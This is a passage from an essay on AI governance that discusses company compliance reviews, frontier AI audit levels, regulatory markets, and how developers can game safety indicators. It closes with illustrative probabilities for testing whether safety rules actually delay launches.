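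Compliance reviews vary greatly in how much they could reveal. In the minimal version that Homewood and colleagues describe, a large accounting firm reads documents about how the company intends to govern itself, such as its public policies and organization charts. The company announces only that a review took place and delays nothing, whatever the reviewer finds. Such a review would provide almost no evidence about restraint. In the most thorough version, the accountants work with experts in the field, interview staff and examine technical systems every year. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

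Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to increase compliance, partly because employees tend to perform better when they know an audit is coming. But they acknowledge that a reviewer may wrongly approve a company to avoid losing a large client, and that staff may withhold information because they fear retaliation or stand to gain when a model launches or the company's value rises. Anonymous interviews and reviewers who sell the company no other services would reduce these problems.

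The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants audits to cover the whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal led by AVERI, defines four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors spend a few weeks or months mostly testing one system. At the second, they also interview staff about how the company makes decisions in practice and read its decision records, including release checklists and records of how staff escalated concerns. The third and fourth levels aim to detect deliberate deception, but Brundage and colleagues did not think them feasible yet.

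The second level is the lowest that could provide much evidence about restraint. Its auditors could see whether safety staff cited a rule before or after executives made a decision. They should also ask what the company planned to do before anyone consulted the rule, a question that an ordinary compliance review leaves out.

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed going further in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Governments would set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum rate of some kind of harm, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulation from one of these competing regulators. Competition could lead to cheaper and better methods, but it could also reward the most lenient regulator, so the government would have to check results and hold every regulator to the required outcomes.

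That check would be difficult for catastrophic risks, because a careless regulator could oversee developers for years before a disaster. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that their model won't work in all circumstances. But a private regulator with several clients could compare each one's behavior before and after a new requirement, using internal records that no outside researcher has today.

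Gallagher objects that none of this proves much if the standards are weak. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the thin framework it wrote for SB 53, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to satisfy. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits need meaningful standards and strong incentives to meet them. Third-party certification of the chemical industry's program produced no clear improvement, which also supports the objection.

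An audit against a weak standard could still help if the auditors publish what the company did and when. Suppose a framework lets a company launch whenever its leaders judge the risk acceptable, so any launch they approve complies. The auditors could still report that the leaders had planned to launch on May 1, that testers found a flaw on April 20, and that the company delayed the launch until May 20 to fix it. Those dates would be evidence about the company's conduct, even though a certificate of compliance would not be.

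### What happens when companies know the score

An indicator becomes less informative when companies know that others will judge them by it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 percent of careful developers publish their safety test results and only 20 percent of careless ones do. An observer who was 30 percent confident that a developer was careful should become 63 percent confident after seeing it publish. If a widely read scorecard then starts giving points for publication, and the shares rise to 95 and 70 percent, seeing the developer publish should raise the observer's confidence from 30 percent to only 37 percent.

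The scorecard may still have done some good, since more developers publish their results. But a reader who still interprets publication as before will overestimate how careful they are. The overestimate is worse when companies can produce the indicator without the conduct it is supposed to indicate. A developer that gets credit for long tests can give outsiders an early version for 30 days and change the model afterward. One that gets credit for delays can announce an unrealistic launch date and then miss it. If auditors examine only one system, the company can steer them toward its safest, a problem Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness".

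Checks work better when the developer can't predict which records will be examined. Suppose a developer makes 50 release decisions in a year and has tidied up the records of five. A reviewer who picks ten decisions at random has about a 69 percent chance of including at least one of the five. If the company picks the ten, the chance may be zero. Records made before anyone proposed to score them are also more trustworthy, as are indicators that are expensive to fake, such as a large sale the company lost to a rival while it delayed a release.

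### What each view predicts for the next costly conflict

Sceptics and defenders can explain almost any past event, so they should state their predictions before the next one. In a useful test case, the rule would be public before the model was finished, and the developer would have set a launch date before it knew the test results. Obeying the rule would delay the launch by at least a month while a rival prepared a comparable model. Delays that a government orders or requests should not count, because sceptics already accept that governments can compel developers.

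Because the two sides disagree about whether a company's own framework counts as part of the patchwork, investigators should record results for voluntary frameworks separately from those for outside pledges and laws. SB 53 makes one framework legally binding, so investigators would also have to check whether staff were worried about the law or only about the company's policy.

The probabilities below are illustrative, but they fit what each side has argued.

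| What the developer does | Sceptics expect | Defenders expect |
|---|---|---|
| Waits because of the rule, as records from before the decision confirm | 10% | 50% |
| Waits for another reason, such as an unfinished product | 25% | 20% |
| Narrows or rewrites the rule, then launches | 45% | 20% |
| Launches in breach of the rule | 20% | 10% |

A reader who starts out evenly divided between the two views should become 83 percent confident that the defenders are right if the developer waits because of the rule, but only 31 percent confident if it rewrites the rule and launches. One case would not settle the matter. After two confirmed cases of waiting, at unrelated companies, the reader's confidence in the defenders should be about 96 percent, and after two rewrites it should be about 16 percent.

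Defenders might respond to a rewrite by saying that the rule had already worked, because the developer built safeguards early in case it needed them. They should therefore also predict that dated budgets and staff plans will show the developer starting this work because of the rule. If the developer started only after alarming results from its own tests, or never started, that defense fails too. Sceptics might respond to a confirmed wait by saying that the developer would have been just as careful without the rule. To make that claim testable, they should say beforehand which records would change their minds, such as a signed launch plan that executives withdrew after lawyers cited the rule.

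An observer would need internal records to tell whether a developer waited because of the rule or for another reason. Without those records, seeing the developer wait would raise a reader's confidence in the defenders from 50 to 67 percent. If the records showed that the developer waited because of the rule, that confidence would instead rise to 83 percent, and if they showed another reason, it would fall to 44 percent.
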